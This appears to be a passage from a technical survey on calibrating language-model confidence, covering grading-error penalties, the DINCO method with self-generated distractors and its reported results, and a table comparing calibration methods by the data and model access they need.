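A defender of the proposal could reply that ordinary benchmarks also set a penalty for errors, which is zero, and that stating the target at least makes the choice visible.

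Grading errors are a more practical problem, and they mainly affect free-text answers. At a target of 90%, marking a right answer wrong changes its score from +1 to −9. If a grader rejected 5% of model Y's right answers, Y's score would fall from 0.30 to about 0.02. Scoring with a heavy penalty for errors therefore requires a much more accurate grader than ordinary scoring does.

### Letting the model write its own options

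A developer can also try to recreate the missing options instead of correcting a free-text score afterwards. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* does this with DINCO, the method described earlier, which divides the model's confidence in its answer by a total that includes its confidence in distractors it generated itself. Wang and Stengel-Eskin use the term "verbalized confidence" for both stated percentages and P(True), and the method works with either.

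The alternatives a model writes may repeat one another or agree with the original answer. A separate language model that detects entailment and contradiction gives each alternative a weight to correct for this. For an answer $a$ with confidence $f(a)$, the corrected confidence is

$$\frac{f(a)}{\max\bigl(1,\; f(a) + \sum_d w_d\, f(d)\bigr)},$$

where $d$ runs over the distractors. The weight $w_d$ is close to 0 if a distractor doesn't contradict the answer, and two distractors with the same meaning count about half each.

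Suppose a model gives a confidence of 0.8 to the birth year 1980, 0.6 to 1990 and 0.8 to "the year 1980". Dividing by the sum of all three would give 0.8 / 2.2 = 0.36, which is too low because the sum counts the same answer twice. Giving the repeated answer a weight of 0 raises the result to 0.8 / 1.4 = 0.57. DINCO then averages this with the model's sampled confidence, so if 40% of its sampled answers say 1980, the final confidence is about 0.49.

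The two scores in the average contain different information. Across 1,000 TriviaQA questions with ten candidate answers each, the answer Qwen3-8B was most likely to write was also the one it rated highest on only 592 questions.

DINCO's ECE was lower than the best alternative method's by an average of 0.077 on TriviaQA, 0.092 on SimpleQA and 0.055 on claims in written biographies. It did better with ten calls to the model than sampled confidence with a hundred, so more computation alone doesn't explain the gain.

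Options that a model writes for itself provide only part of the benefit of a list supplied with the question. In Chhikara's experiment, a supplied list improved calibration mainly by raising accuracy. DINCO, which uses self-written options, lowers the model's confidence to match its accuracy but doesn't change the answer, so the answer is just as likely to be wrong.

The correction also depends on the model giving substantial confidence to its own alternatives. A model that has learned a falsehood might rate that answer at 0.95 and two alternatives at 0.03 each, which leaves the corrected confidence at 0.94. Sampled confidence, the other half of the average, would probably be high too.

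### Choosing a correction

The methods differ in what they require from a developer, and few of them come with a test of transfer between formats.

| Method | Data needed | Model access needed | Evidence of transfer between formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Graded questions from the new task | Token probabilities | No clean test; borrowed temperatures often fail |
| Thermometer | Graded questions from other tasks, ungraded ones from the new task | Token probabilities and internal states | No test |
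| LITCAB | Right and wrong answers for each task | Internal states and logits | No test |
| Kapoor and colleagues' trained judge | About 1,000 graded answers | Weights of the judging model | Works in both directions; harder from options to free text |
| ADVICE | One or two thousand questions with a right and a wrong answer | Model weights | Works from free text to options; weaker on hard questions |
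| CALM | Questions with answers, plus ungraded questions | Model weights | No clean test |
| RLCR | Questions with answers that can be checked | Model weights | Good results on unfamiliar tasks; no separate test of format |
| DINCO | None | Repeated calls; token probabilities help | Nothing to transfer, since it runs afresh on each question |

Someone who can reach a model only through a commercial service can't retrain it, but they can still use DINCO or move the model's answer into the user's turn before asking for a rating. They could also train an open model to judge the commercial model's answers, since Kapoor and colleagues found that judges work across models.

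A developer who can afford to grade only about a thousand answers is better off grading free-text ones. They cost more to grade than multiple-choice answers, but a correction trained on them is more likely to still work when the format changes. People can then grade a few dozen answers from the real task, kept out of training, to check whether the model's confidence still roughly matches its accuracy.
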